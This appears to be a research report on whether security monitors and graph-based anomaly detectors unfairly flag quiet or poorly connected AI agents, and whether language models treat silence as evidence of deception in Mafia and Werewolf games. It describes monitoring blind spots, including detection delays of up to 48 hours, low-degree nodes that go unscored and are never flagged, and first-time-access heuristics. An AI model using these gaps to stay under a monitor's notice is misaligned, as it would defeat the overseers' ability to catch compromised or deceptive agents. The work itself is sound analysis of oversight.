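| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach something it doesn't usually access | Yes |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Yes |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach something it has no permission for | No |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user already considered risky | No |
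| Confirmed compromised | An administrator confirms that someone has taken over the agent | No |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches a known attack pattern | No |

Inactivity doesn't trigger any of these detections, but a harmless agent that has rarely interacted could be flagged when it starts work. Microsoft's documentation for agents mentions a baseline but gives no learning period or minimum size for a spike. If the first two detections run from the first day, almost anything a new agent does could count as unusual. If they start later, only the other four apply to a harmful new agent until then.

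The failed access detection may also flag honest new agents more often than established ones, even though it doesn't use a baseline. A company may well have forgotten to give a new agent a permission it needs, in which case the agent's first attempt to open a shared calendar, for example, fails.

A single detection is enough to put an agent on the list of risky agents, according to Microsoft. But by default, the blocking policy applies only to agents at high risk, a level Microsoft reserves for cases where it is highly confident that someone has compromised the account. An isolated spike by a quiet agent may therefore lead only to an investigation.

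All the agent detections run after the event, and their results can take up to 48 hours to appear. The payroll agent could finish its 400 sign-ins on Tuesday and not be blocked until Thursday. An agent that copied customer files on Tuesday could also go unblocked until Thursday.

In its deployment guidance, Microsoft rates the blocking policy's effect on users as low, reasoning that "legitimate agents are unaffected". That seems too optimistic, since Microsoft also gives administrators a way to mark false positives. There seem to be no published figures on how often Entra wrongly flags agents, or on whether it wrongly flags quiet ones more often.

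### Alerts for first-time access

Many security products raise an alert when an account opens a machine or application for the first time. Attackers who have just broken in often do this because they don't know the network, but anyone new to the network does it too.

Suppose an honest agent uses ten systems, each equally often. After *n* uses, the chance that the next one involves a system it has never opened is 0.9ⁿ, which is 81% after two uses and 0.5% after 50. A busy agent and a quiet agent each set off at most ten alerts, one per system, but the busy one sets them off in its first week or so. An agent sets off 6.5 alerts on average over its first ten uses. Most of the customs specialist's work could therefore look suspicious for five years, because it has only two jobs a year.

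Lin (2017) wrote in *First-time Access to an Asset* that it was an "open secret" among practitioners that alerts about first-time access were mostly noise. Lin is the chief data scientist at Exabeam, which sells behaviour monitoring software. Exabeam's method predicts which assets a user will open from what similar users open, much as a streaming service recommends films. If Alice's colleagues in accounts use the invoice server, the system can predict that she will eventually open it too and drop the alert when she first does.

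*Sharpening First-Time Access Alerts for Insider Threat Detection* (Lin, 2022) describes how Tang, Hu and Lin tested this in 2017 on records from a real company network. Because attacks are rare, they assumed that all the real alerts were harmless. They imitated attacks by pairing users with machines or programs those users would be unlikely to use, such as ones that neither they nor their peers had ever used. They got the best predictions when they defined peers by department and security group together.

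For access to machines, shared files and printers, and network zones, the method removed close to half of the harmless alerts and still caught nearly all the imitation attacks. For programs that users ran on their own computers, removing half of the harmless alerts meant missing about 10% of the imitation attacks, probably because attackers and ordinary users run many of the same programs. These results may overstate how well the method works, because an imitation attack on a machine that no peer has ever used is easy for a peer-based method to catch. A real attacker could stick to the machines that everyone in the department uses.

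Low-interaction accounts did not benefit. Tang and colleagues excluded users who had accessed very few systems, because there was too little data to learn from, and kept all their alerts. Suppose a company gets 1,000 harmless alerts a day, 300 of them from such accounts. Halving the other 700 leaves 650 alerts, and the share from low-interaction accounts rises from 30% to 46%. Analysts have fewer alerts to read, but a low-interaction account is as likely to be flagged as before.

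Exabeam also assigned a higher risk to a user's first access to a system if none of the user's peers had ever opened it. This comparison can make a specialist's normal work look more dangerous. The customs agent, for example, may be the only one in the company that needs the wildlife permit database.

Wang, Hallgren and Larson (2024) wrote in *A Graph-based Framework for Reducing False Positives in Authentication Alerts* that false alarms were still a prominent problem for sign-in alerts. There seems to be no equivalent of the 2017 test for AI agents. The closest research, *TraceAegis* (2025), uses a different kind of record. Its detector classifies each run of an agent as normal or abnormal from the tools the agent called, their inputs and outputs, and the order of the calls. It collects this data from network traffic, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning.

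This could help agents that sign in rarely but do a lot each time. An agent with two sign-ins may have made 300 tool calls, and trial tasks could add more.

### Disabling dormant accounts

The rules discussed so far react to something an account does. Many organisations also disable accounts for doing nothing.

The best-known rule on inactive accounts is control AC-2(3) in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It requires organisations to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, violate policy, or have been inactive for a period the organisation chooses. CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts* lists the control in NIST's standard set for moderate- and high-impact systems.

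An unused account is a risk even if its owner is honest, because it keeps its permissions and gives attackers another way in without benefiting the organisation. Its owner may also not notice an intruder, according to a related NIST requirement reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*. CIS, a non-profit that publishes security guidelines, warns that attackers frequently use inactive accounts, including those of former employees and contractors, to pass as legitimate users.

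Microsoft warns that dormant AI agents can keep their access long after their purpose has ended. For example, if a team builds an agent for a three-week project and forgets about it, the agent's password can still work two years later. Microsoft recommends making a person responsible for every agent and automatically removing access the agent no longer needs.

CIS's safeguard *5.3* recommends a limit of 45 days of inactivity. TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management*, a policy at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, allows 180 days and then requires the account to be disabled within 24 hours. If the customs specialist's two jobs a year arrive at random, 78% of the gaps between them will exceed 45 days, and 37% will exceed 180. The payroll agent that works once a year would lose access every year under either limit.

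For an honest agent, a disabled account is usually less serious than a false accusation, because an administrator can restore it without deciding whether the agent did anything wrong. But the delay could matter if the tax forms are due that afternoon. NIST also blurs the distinction between inactivity and anomaly by justifying the control as a way to disable "expired, inactive, or otherwise anomalous accounts".

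NIST does exempt infrequently used accounts from automatic disabling, such as those kept for special tasks or for emergencies when the network is down. An organisation could reasonably put the customs and payroll agents in this category. It would then have to protect them in some other way, because a powerful account that nobody uses for eleven months is attractive to intruders.

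## Do graph-based detectors make more mistakes about poorly connected agents?

When an agent has too little history of its own, a detector can look at the other agents that it deals with. A new agent that trades mostly with known fraudsters is more suspicious than one that trades with established companies. But agents with few interactions usually have few links too, so this evidence tends to be missing when an agent's own history is short.

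### Averaging over neighbours

Many of these detectors use a graph neural network, a model that describes each node in a graph (here, an agent) partly by its neighbours, the nodes linked to it. Each node starts with a list of numbers, such as how many jobs the agent has done and how much it charges. The network averages these numbers over the node's neighbours, multiplies the average by weights learned in training, and uses the result to update the node's description. Repeating this step brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours. A final step turns the description into a label, such as "honest" or "harmful", or into an anomaly score.

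An average over few neighbours is noisy. If the neighbours' values are independent and have standard deviation *σ*, the average over *d* neighbours has a standard error of *σ*/√*d*. This is 0.71*σ* with 2 neighbours and 0.14*σ* with 50.

Suppose a detector flags any agent whose neighbour average is more than one standard deviation from normal. An honest agent's neighbours are a random sample of the population, while a harmful agent's neighbours come from a group that averages 1.5 standard deviations above normal. If the values are normally distributed, the error rates are as follows.

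| Neighbours | Standard error | Honest agents flagged | Harmful agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 32% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.5% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 50 | 0.14 | practically 0 | 0.02% |

Unlike this fixed cut-off, a trained network could learn to treat weak evidence as normal. It would then wrongly flag fewer honest agents with few links, but miss more of the harmful ones. Real neighbours are also rarely independent, which usually makes their average noisier than in the table.

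### Degree bias from 2020 to 2026

Researchers call this problem degree bias, after a node's degree, or number of links. They first studied it mainly on networks of academic papers, where the task is to predict a paper's topic from its text and citations. Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, found that error rates fell as degree rose, partly because low-degree nodes were less likely to have a neighbour that was already labelled. They also calculated that a node's influence on an untrained network grows with the square root of its degree, so a node with 50 links has five times the influence of a node with two.

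In *GRAPHPATCHER*, Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that a standard network's accuracy differed by roughly 20% between well-connected and poorly connected nodes. They trained a second model to invent neighbours for the poorly connected ones. In training, they hid some of a node's real neighbours, and the model tried to restore the standard network's original prediction. This raised accuracy on poorly connected nodes by up to 6.5% without reducing accuracy on other nodes, whereas several earlier fixes had reduced it. For an AI agent, though, an invented neighbour, such as a customer, would only be a guess based on other agents, much like a prior.

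By 2024 there were many explanations of degree bias. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, surveyed 38 papers and found that the explanations were often poorly tested and sometimes contradictory. They then worked out a limit on how often a network should make mistakes. Let the margin be the amount by which the network's score for the right label exceeds its score for some wrong label. If the margin is positive on average, the probability that the network prefers the wrong label is at most

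1 / (1 + *R*), where *R* = (average margin)² / (variance of the margin)

For a simplified network that averages over neighbours once, the guaranteed value of *R* is proportional to 1 / (1 + 1/*d*), all else being equal. Suppose this value is 4 for a node with a huge number of neighbours, so its error rate is at most 20%. The value is then 2.7 for a node with two neighbours, which limits the error rate to 27%, and 2 for a node with one neighbour, which limits it to 33%. The network also uses the node's own features, which don't depend on its degree, and this keeps the difference from being larger. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that a particular low-degree node will have a higher error rate.

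The margin also tends to be larger when a node's neighbours share its label, so an agent with three very similar customers could be easier to classify than one with 50 unrelated customers. Noise doesn't explain every case. Some networks scale each neighbour's contribution by the degrees of both nodes instead of taking a plain average. When Subramonian and colleagues tested such a network on a set of linked documents, its descriptions of low-degree nodes often varied less than those of high-degree nodes, but it generally learned to classify the low-degree nodes more slowly.

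Newer models have reduced degree bias in some cases but haven't removed it. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared twelve methods, including five recent ones designed to work across many kinds of graph. They measured each method's accuracy on the best-connected and worst-connected fifths of nodes. Most methods did better on the well-connected nodes in all four highlighted data sets, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the data. GFT, one of the recent models, had a gap of 14.6 percentage points on one data set and 3.6 on another. The method with the smallest gap was different for each of the four data sets, so an operator can't pick one method as the fairest for all of them.

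*Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning* (2025) found that a graph transformer, a newer type of model, also misclassified nodes with few links more often. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, found the same bias in neural networks built to withstand tampering with a graph's links. Training that gives more weight to hard-to-learn nodes can help. In *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025), this method improved results for nodes with a single link by more than 10% over a standard network.

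### Anomalies with few links

In most of these studies, a network sorted nodes by topic. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning on Anomaly Detection*, studied how to find abnormal nodes without labelled examples, a task closer to monitoring agents.

The researchers were most interested in detectors that learn how well nodes usually match their neighbours. In training, the detector compares each node with a sample of its own neighbourhood and a sample of another node's, and learns to score the first pair near 1 and the second near 0. A node's anomaly score is the second score minus the first, averaged over many samples. Normal nodes score near −1, while a node scores near 0 if it matches its own neighbours no better than it matches another node's.

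If an abnormal node has only one or two neighbours, the samples hardly vary. Xu and colleagues argue that the detector can then learn to accept the unusual match as normal. They tested eleven detectors on six data sets and measured the AUC separately for low-degree and high-degree nodes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows results for four of the detectors on a network of academic papers and a network of Bitcoin traders.

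| Detector | Papers, low degree | Papers, high degree | Traders, low degree | Traders, high degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| ANEMONE | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| GRADATE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| AD-GCL | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

GRADATE did well on well-connected traders but no better than chance on the rest. Xu and colleagues designed their own method, AD-GCL, to improve results for low-degree nodes by borrowing neighbours from similar nodes. It had the best AUC for low-degree nodes in both networks, but it also improved results for high-degree nodes. Among the papers, the gap between the two groups was 13 points with AD-GCL and 9 with ANEMONE.

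A few detectors did better on low-degree nodes in some data sets, though some of those detectors were weak overall. A low AUC doesn't show whether a detector flags honest nodes, misses harmful ones, or both. Xu and colleagues' explanation suggests that missed anomalies are the larger problem. They are concerned about cases like shell companies that commit one fraud and close before they can build up many links.

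### A detector with no score for most nodes

In *NeighborDiv*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare a node's neighbours with each other instead of with the node. They reasoned that a normal node's neighbours are usually fairly alike. A fraudster may deal with a mixture of unrelated groups, while the accounts around a bot farm may be almost identical.

The method measures how similar each pair of neighbours is and takes the variance of these similarities, *D*. It then calculates how far *D* is from the median for the whole graph:

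Δ = |*D* − median of *D*|

Finally, it rescales Δ to give the scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method needs no training. Its AUC averaged 0.65 across seven data sets, the highest average of the eleven methods Wei and colleagues compared, and ranged from 0.51 on Reddit data to 0.91 on a financial network.

A node with fewer than two neighbours has no pairs of neighbours to compare, so Wei and colleagues give it a neutral score of 0. This hardly matters in the financial network, where 99.8% of nodes have at least two neighbours. In Questions, a data set from a question-and-answer website, only 27.7% do. Of its 48,921 nodes, 17,603 have no neighbours and 17,751 have one. Unrated agents in the ERC-8004 registries would also have too few neighbours to compare if a detector built its graph from ratings.

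By default, NeighborDiv flags nodes that score more than one standard deviation above the mean. A node with a neutral score of 0 is exactly at the mean, so the detector never flags it, whatever it has done. The neutral scores also make other nodes easier to flag. In the Questions dataset, they reduce the overall standard deviation from 1 to √0.277, or about 0.53, so the threshold for well-connected nodes is roughly half what it would be without them.

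A node with exactly two neighbours has only one pair of neighbours, so the formula takes the variance of a single number, which is zero. Every such node therefore gets the same score as a bot farm whose neighbours are identical. A node needs at least three neighbours before its score depends on who they are.

Wei and colleagues tested two alternatives to the neutral score. They either gave unscorable nodes the median score of the scorable nodes or left them out of the evaluation.

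| Treatment of nodes with fewer than two neighbours | Average AUC, seven data sets | YelpChi | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | 0.647 | 0.615 | 0.583 |
| Median score | 0.634 | 0.547 | 0.607 |
| Left out | 0.643 | 0.516 | 0.627 |

The averages barely change, and Wei and colleagues conclude that their main results don't depend on the choice. But the averages hide large differences in opposite directions. On YelpChi, a set of online reviews, the detector performed close to chance on the nodes it could score. Most of its apparent success came from where it ranked the third it couldn't score.

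Giving poorly connected nodes the median score instead of 0 made the results worse on YelpChi and better on Questions. The median is probably below 0, because a few nodes with very large deviations pull up the mean, so the change makes poorly connected nodes look less suspicious. The results therefore suggest that these nodes were more likely than average to be anomalies on YelpChi and less likely on Questions. An operator who doesn't know which is true of its own network can't choose the right fallback score in advance. Wei and colleagues say they haven't solved the problem of detecting anomalies among poorly connected nodes, and suggest using another kind of detector for them.

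### Sybil defences and honest newcomers

Graph-based Sybil defences rely on links that are hard to fake. An attacker can freely link its own identities together, but it can't create a link to an honest party without that party's cooperation or a real payment. These defences therefore treat an identity as more trustworthy the better connected it is to identities that are already trusted.

Honest newcomers can look exactly like Sybils under this approach. Suppose 50 new agents deal mostly with each other, and one has done a single job for an established company. An attacker with 50 identities who has done one job for the same company would produce the same graph, so a defence that uses only links has to treat the two groups alike.

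Some defences limit how much a newcomer can do instead of rejecting it. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system for online markets called Bazaar, which treats past payments as links between users, each with a capacity equal to the amount paid. It considers a purchase safe only if the maximum flow through these links between buyer and seller exceeds the price. An honest seller whose only past sale was for $20 could pass this test for a $10 order but not for a $50 one, and a seller with no past sales would fail at any price.

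An operator can also remove poorly connected identities before the analysis. This may improve the results for the identities that remain, but the removed ones get no verdict and are left out of any accuracy figure. In the Questions dataset, removing everyone with fewer than two links would exclude 72% of nodes. It would also take links from some of the remaining nodes, which could leave them with fewer than two as well.

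### Unrated providers in Anduin

Anduin is a reputation system for AI agents that buy services from each other. It uses payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for web services automatically. Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million of these payments over 157 days in 2026. The median payment was one cent.

To rate a provider for a particular buyer, Anduin looks for other buyers who have paid both that provider and one the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues call these buyers co-users. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a translation service. One co-user has paid $8 to the translation service and $8 to a new mapping service, and another has paid $1 to each. The simplest version of Anduin treats payments as pipes, as Bazaar does, and rates the mapping service at 4 because no more than $4 can flow out of the buyer. A second version counts each co-user separately and gives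 4 + 1 = 5. A third multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users and gives 8.

The third version best combined accuracy with resistance to fraud. It correctly predicted the next new provider for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. A cheat would have had to spend $8,259 to put a fake provider at the top of every test buyer's list. The same attack would have cost $358 if Anduin had simply counted co-users.

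The drawback of this protection is that a new provider has no rating until a co-user pays it. EigenTrust gives newcomers the same zero as known cheats, and Anduin leaves them off the list, so a buyer who chooses from the list won't hire them in either case. Finding one customer may not be enough, because that customer and the next potential buyer must have a provider in common. Anduin also can't rate any provider for a new buyer until that buyer has paid one. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of vetted providers.

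Providers with few customers can also lose their ratings. Anduin counts only recent payments, which in the main tests meant those from the last 90 days. If the customs specialist's two jobs a year arrive at random, there is a 61% chance that it has had none in that period and has disappeared from the graph.

The tests don't measure how much business honest newcomers lose. Ramji and colleagues considered only the 3,649 providers that at least two buyers had paid in the 90-day period, out of 50,390 in the full 157 days of data. They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who went on to pay one of those 3,649 for the first time. Even then, Anduin's list omitted the buyer's chosen provider 9% of the time, and 30% of the time with only 15 days of payments.

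### Teams of language-model agents

Several new detectors apply graph methods to teams of language-model agents. *G-Safeguard* (2025) treats each agent as a node and builds a graph from the messages they exchange. A graph neural network trained on labelled examples identifies compromised agents, and the system then cuts links to stop false information from spreading. *BlindGuard* (2025), by contrast, is meant for previously unseen attacks. *SentinelAgent* (2025) looks for anomalies in single agents, in the links between them and in whole chains of actions, with a language model overseeing the process.

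In these teams, the designer usually determines an agent's degree, whatever the agent's record. If ten agents pass messages along a chain, the two at the ends have one neighbour each, however long they have been working. They may still write many messages, so a detector that reads the text has more evidence about them than you would expect from their degree.

Degree could still matter where a detector relies on agreement between neighbours. *SAIGuard* (2026), another defence for agent teams, includes among its baselines one such detector, which looks for agents whose messages don't fit well with those of their neighbours. An honest agent at the end of a chain could look suspicious if its only neighbour is wrong. Cutting links could make this worse, because an agent that loses its only neighbour has no other agent's messages to support its own.

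It is unclear whether these detectors make more mistakes about poorly connected agents, because no breakdown of errors by number of connections has been found for any of them. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) measures how well its detector separates attackers from normal agents and what share of agents end up behaving badly, but neither measure shows which normal agents were flagged as attackers.

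In that study, the detector always labels the three agents with the highest anomaly scores as attackers. If a team has only one attacker, the detector mislabels at least two honest agents. If scores for poorly connected agents are noisier, those agents will be among the top three more often than their behaviour justifies. Researchers control who talks to whom, so they could check this fairly easily by running the same honest agent at the centre of a team and at its edge, and counting how often the detector flags it in each position.

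## Is silence evidence of deception, and do language models treat it as such?

An agent with few links may still write a lot, and a language model can read what it writes. If the agent writes hardly anything, the model has to judge it partly on its silence, which could mean that the agent is hiding something or that it had nothing to do.

### How much silence should count

Silence counts against an agent only if deceptive agents are silent more often than honest ones. The strength of the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*:

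share of deceptive agents that are quiet / share of honest agents that are quiet

If the ratio is 1, silence is no evidence either way. If it is below 1, a quiet agent is more likely than average to be honest. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a quiet agent is deceptive = odds that any agent is deceptive × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents are deceptive, and that 60% of the deceptive agents and 20% of the honest ones are quiet. A deceptive agent is then three times as likely to be quiet as an honest one.

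| | Quiet | Not quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 6 | 4 |
| Honest | 198 | 792 |

In a population of 1,000 agents, 10 of them deceptive, a monitor that flags every quiet agent flags 6 deceptive agents and 198 honest ones, so only 2.9% of its flags are right. Most flags are wrong because honest agents outnumber deceivers by 99 to 1, even though silence is three times as common among deceivers. The monitor also misses the four deceivers that aren't quiet.

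For half of the flags to be right, deceivers would have to be quiet 99 times as often as honest agents. Even if every deceiver were quiet, only about 1% of honest agents could be.

Silence can still be useful alongside other evidence. If deceptive agents are 33 times as likely as honest ones to try to open files they have no permission for, an agent that does this has a 25% chance of being deceptive. If it is also quiet, and the two signs are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply (33 × 3 = 99) and the chance rises to 50%.

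Silence can't be strong evidence of deception where most honest agents are quiet. If 80% of them are, a deceiver is at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to be quiet as an honest agent, even if every deceiver is quiet. In the ERC-8004 registries, four out of five agents have no ratings. If honest agents there are unrated about as often as the rest, a missing rating is almost no evidence of deception.

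### Do deceptive people say less?

These rates are hard to measure among real agents because nobody knows which ones are deceptive. Researchers often study games instead, where they know every player's role. In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players are secretly deceivers and know who their partners are. They eliminate an honest player each night, and each day the survivors discuss who the deceivers might be and then vote someone out.

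de Ruiter and Kachergis (2018), in *The Mafiascum Dataset*, studied 685 games from an internet forum where one day of play usually lasts two weeks. They collected everything each player wrote in each game. Deceivers posted less often than honest players but wrote longer posts, and there was no significant difference in the number of words they wrote per day.

Both effects were small. If you took a random deceiver and a random honest player, and guessed that the one who posted less often was the deceiver, you would be right 54.7% of the time. Guessing that the deceiver wrote the longer posts would work 55.2% of the time. (The caption of the table with these figures gives the opposite direction, but the text consistently gives this one.)

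We can turn the first figure into a rough likelihood ratio by assuming that posting rates are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. A cut-off that flags the quietest 20% of honest players would also flag 25% of deceivers, a ratio of 1.25. In the example with 1,000 agents, only 1.2% of flags would be correct.

We can learn little from these data about players who were almost completely silent, because the researchers discarded anyone who wrote fewer than 50 words. Players on the forum are also expected to post at least every 48 hours, and those who can't continue are replaced. Deceptive roles averaged 0.35 replacements each and honest roles 0.33, so dropping out was hardly a sign of deception.

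Earlier studies had mixed results on whether deceivers write less. As de Ruiter and Kachergis recount, a meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues (2015) found that deceivers generally produced fewer words, and Zhou and Sung (2008) found the same in 1,192 Chinese Mafia games. But in a 2004 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students arguing by email for a solution they knew to be wrong wrote more than students arguing for their real views. A deceiver who only wants to avoid attention may do better to say little, but persuading someone takes arguments.

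In another set of Mafia games, silent players were more often honest than players who wrote messages. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, analysed 44 online games with 421 paid participants. Only 3 of the 87 deceivers (3.4%) never wrote a message, compared with 69 of the 334 honest players (20.7%), which gives silence a likelihood ratio of about 0.17 for deception.

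Much of this difference may have come from the rules. Each game began at night, so the deceivers could eliminate an honest player who had not yet had a chance to speak. If all 44 of these victims are among the silent players, then 25 of the other 290 honest players (8.6%) were silent by choice. That makes the ratio 0.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The counts may also include messages that deceivers sent each other at night, which would make the deceivers look more talkative.

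Ibraheem and colleagues trained language models to identify the deceivers from what players wrote, but the researchers automatically treated players who wrote nothing as honest. This rule worked well in their games, but a company that used it to monitor AI agents would clear every agent that had not yet done anything.

In *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025), people seem to have been suspicious of talkative players. The researchers ran 21 games in which one language-model agent played with people in a group chat and decided for itself when to write. The program encouraged the agent to write more when it fell below its share of the messages and less when it went above, because the researchers reasoned that either extreme could look suspicious. They report evidence only that talking too much did, as the players who had sent the most messages were the most likely to be voted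 out.

Accused players probably write more to defend themselves, so this may not mean that talking made them look guilty. The result is also weak evidence of how language models judge each other, because most of the voters were human.

### A silent villager in Werewolf

*Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024) includes a game log in which language models called a player's silence suspicious. The game had seven players, two of them werewolves. A person played one werewolf, and GLM-3, a Chinese language model, played everyone else.

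On the first day, the program announced that one of the honest villagers had said nothing. The human werewolf spoke next and suggested that the silence might show fear and guilt. The other werewolf agreed, and three honest players then repeated the suspicion. The villager got two votes that day but survived. On the second day, the villager explained that they had stayed quiet to gather information, but was voted out anyway, and the werewolves went on to win. One of the models still brought up the villager's silence on the third day, after the villager had left the game.

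The quiet villager may have made a formatting error rather than chosen to stay silent. When the program couldn't read a model's output, it told the other players that the model had "said nothing". GLM-3 also sometimes accused players of silence before their turn to speak.

It is also unclear how much the accusations affected the vote. Only two of the five remaining players voted against the villager on the second day. One was the human playing a werewolf, and the other had just named two other players as suspicious. In a second log, with GLM-3 in every role, an honest player called another honest player's silence a possible sign of guilt, but the silent player survived the vote.

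These are individual games with a model from early 2024, so they show only that such accusations can happen. A sample Werewolf game in *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) contains a similar warning about players who "speak just enough to seem engaged". In *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023), Lan, Hu and colleagues let language models choose to stay silent in Avalon, another game with secret roles. Their measures included how often agents won, led and persuaded others, but not whether other players trusted silent agents less.

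### When a missing statement gave deceivers away

A much larger experiment found that language models can make good use of what a player leaves out. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) analysed 7,416 games of Mafia with 8 to 100 players. Nearly all the players were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After each game, every agent rewrote its private strategy notes and carried them into the next game.

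In one version, every player wrote a statement before seeing anyone else's. In the first games, 91% of honest players' statements included an explicit claim to be an ordinary citizen, compared with 30% of deceivers'. Deceivers' statements therefore omitted the claim much more often (70% against 9%), a likelihood ratio of 7.8.

The first day's vote removed a deceiver in 13 of 23 games, compared with about four expected from random voting. Almost none of these deceivers had claimed to be citizens. Huang and Xiao estimate that the missing claim explained about 40% of the difference between how deceivers and honest players fared in the vote, so the agents seem to have used other clues as well.

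Leaving out the claim soon stopped being a useful clue to deception because most honest players left it out too. The share of honest players who made the claim fell to 21% by the second and third games and later settled at 13%, compared with less than 1% of deceivers. Deceivers were then only about 1.1 times as likely as honest players to leave it out. The accuracy of the first day's votes fell from three times chance to 1.2 times.

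Making the claim was still strong evidence of honesty, since only 4 of the 935 players who made it in later games were deceivers. But honest players who made it were 1.37 times as likely as expected to be eliminated that night. This could explain why they stopped, although the agents mostly didn't mention this risk in their notes until much later. Even agents who didn't discuss claims in their notes had mostly stopped making them by the second game.

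Speaking early seems to have put agents at a disadvantage in these games. When players spoke in turn, the first speaker lost the vote 1.66 times as often as chance would predict. The effect was larger for honest players (1.72) than for deceivers (1.25). Later speakers named the first speaker in 49% of their statements, perhaps because they had little else to discuss.

Huang and Xiao also ran games in which nobody could make statements. In these games, with 46 players including five deceivers, the honest side won 29% of the time, compared with 70% when everyone wrote statements at the same time. When everyone is silent, nobody stands out for being quiet, but the group has less evidence for identifying deceivers.

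All of this concerns silence about one subject. Apart from technical failures, every player in the first version made a statement each day, so the experiment didn't test whether agents distrust a player who says less overall.

### How much a game resembles monitoring

In a seven-player game with two werewolves, 29% of players are deceivers. The share should be far lower among the agents a company monitors. The table shows how likely a quiet player or agent is to be deceptive if the likelihood ratios from these studies held in each setting.

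| Type of silence | Likelihood ratio | If 2 of 7 are deceptive | If 1 in 100 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example with 1,000 agents | 3 | 55% | 2.9% |
| Posting rarely, from de Ruiter and Kachergis | 1.25 | 33% | 1.2% |
| Writing nothing, from Ibraheem and colleagues, without first-night victims | 0.4 | 14% | 0.4% |
| Not claiming to be a citizen, first games of Huang and Xiao | 7.8 | 76% | 7.3% |
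| Not claiming to be a citizen, later games | 1.1 | 31% | 1.1% |

With a ratio of 3, voting against the quiet player makes sense in Werewolf, but flagging the quiet agent at work is wrong 97% of the time. So a language model that plays Werewolf well could make a poor monitor if it applied the same standard.

The game's rules also push players to accuse someone. Huang and Xiao required each group to vote out one player a day, so a player could be voted out on weak suspicion if nobody else looked worse. Du and Zhang allowed players to abstain, but the honest side could still win only by voting out the werewolves. A monitor, by contrast, can leave every agent alone if none of them has done anything wrong.

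Players also have reasons to accuse others unfairly. The human werewolf in Du and Zhang's log gained by casting suspicion on an honest villager. A company's own monitor normally has no such motive, but an agent that rates its competitors in a marketplace might. If language models readily repeat each other's accusations, as GLM-3 did, one dishonest rater could seriously harm a quiet competitor.

The biggest difference is probably why an agent is quiet. Players in a discussion normally get a turn to speak, so silence usually means that they chose not to speak or that something broke. The customs specialist is quiet because almost nobody imports live reptiles. A monitor that knows how many requests an agent received could distinguish an agent that ignored 50 questions from one that received none.

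For these reasons, games probably exaggerate how much a language-model monitor would penalise silence. But a monitor could still be biased against quiet agents, particularly if its instructions are to look for agents that are hiding something.

### Testing a language-model monitor

None of these experiments varied how much one agent said while keeping everything else the same. The method Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* could be adapted to do this. They saved 30 games of Werewolf at the start of each day, then replayed the day with one player's messages reworded. The other players rated that player's reliability from 1 to 10.

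The researchers also replayed each day without rewording, because the same model can respond differently each time. This alone changed 14.2% of the other players' votes and moved the reliability ratings by an average of 0.62 points. Simpler or more sophisticated language moved the ratings by only about 0.01 points more. The share of votes it changed was about four percentage points higher than with a neutral rewording, but this could be chance given how many comparisons the researchers made.

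To test silence, researchers could delete some of an honest player's messages instead of rewording them. Deleting an argument would also remove information, so they should start with messages that have no bearing on anyone's role, such as greetings. They could also give the other players different reasons for the silence, for example that the player declined to speak, had no turn or had a technical fault. If suspicion rose equally in all three cases, the models would be penalising silence regardless of its cause.

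Suspicion and votes need to be measured separately. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, kept a running estimate of each player's likely role during games of Werewolf. The agents' actions matched the recommendations based on these estimates only about 21% of the time. A model could therefore become more suspicious of a quiet player without changing its vote, or the reverse.

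Researchers could test monitoring directly, without a game, by taking 200-action logs from honest agents and shortening copies to 20 and 2 actions. They would tell the monitor what share of agents are deceptive, then ask how likely each agent is to be deceptive and whether to flag it. If the monitor flags 5% of honest agents with long logs, the researchers would need about 430 separate logs of each length for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% with shorter logs. Using long and short versions of the same logs could reduce that number.

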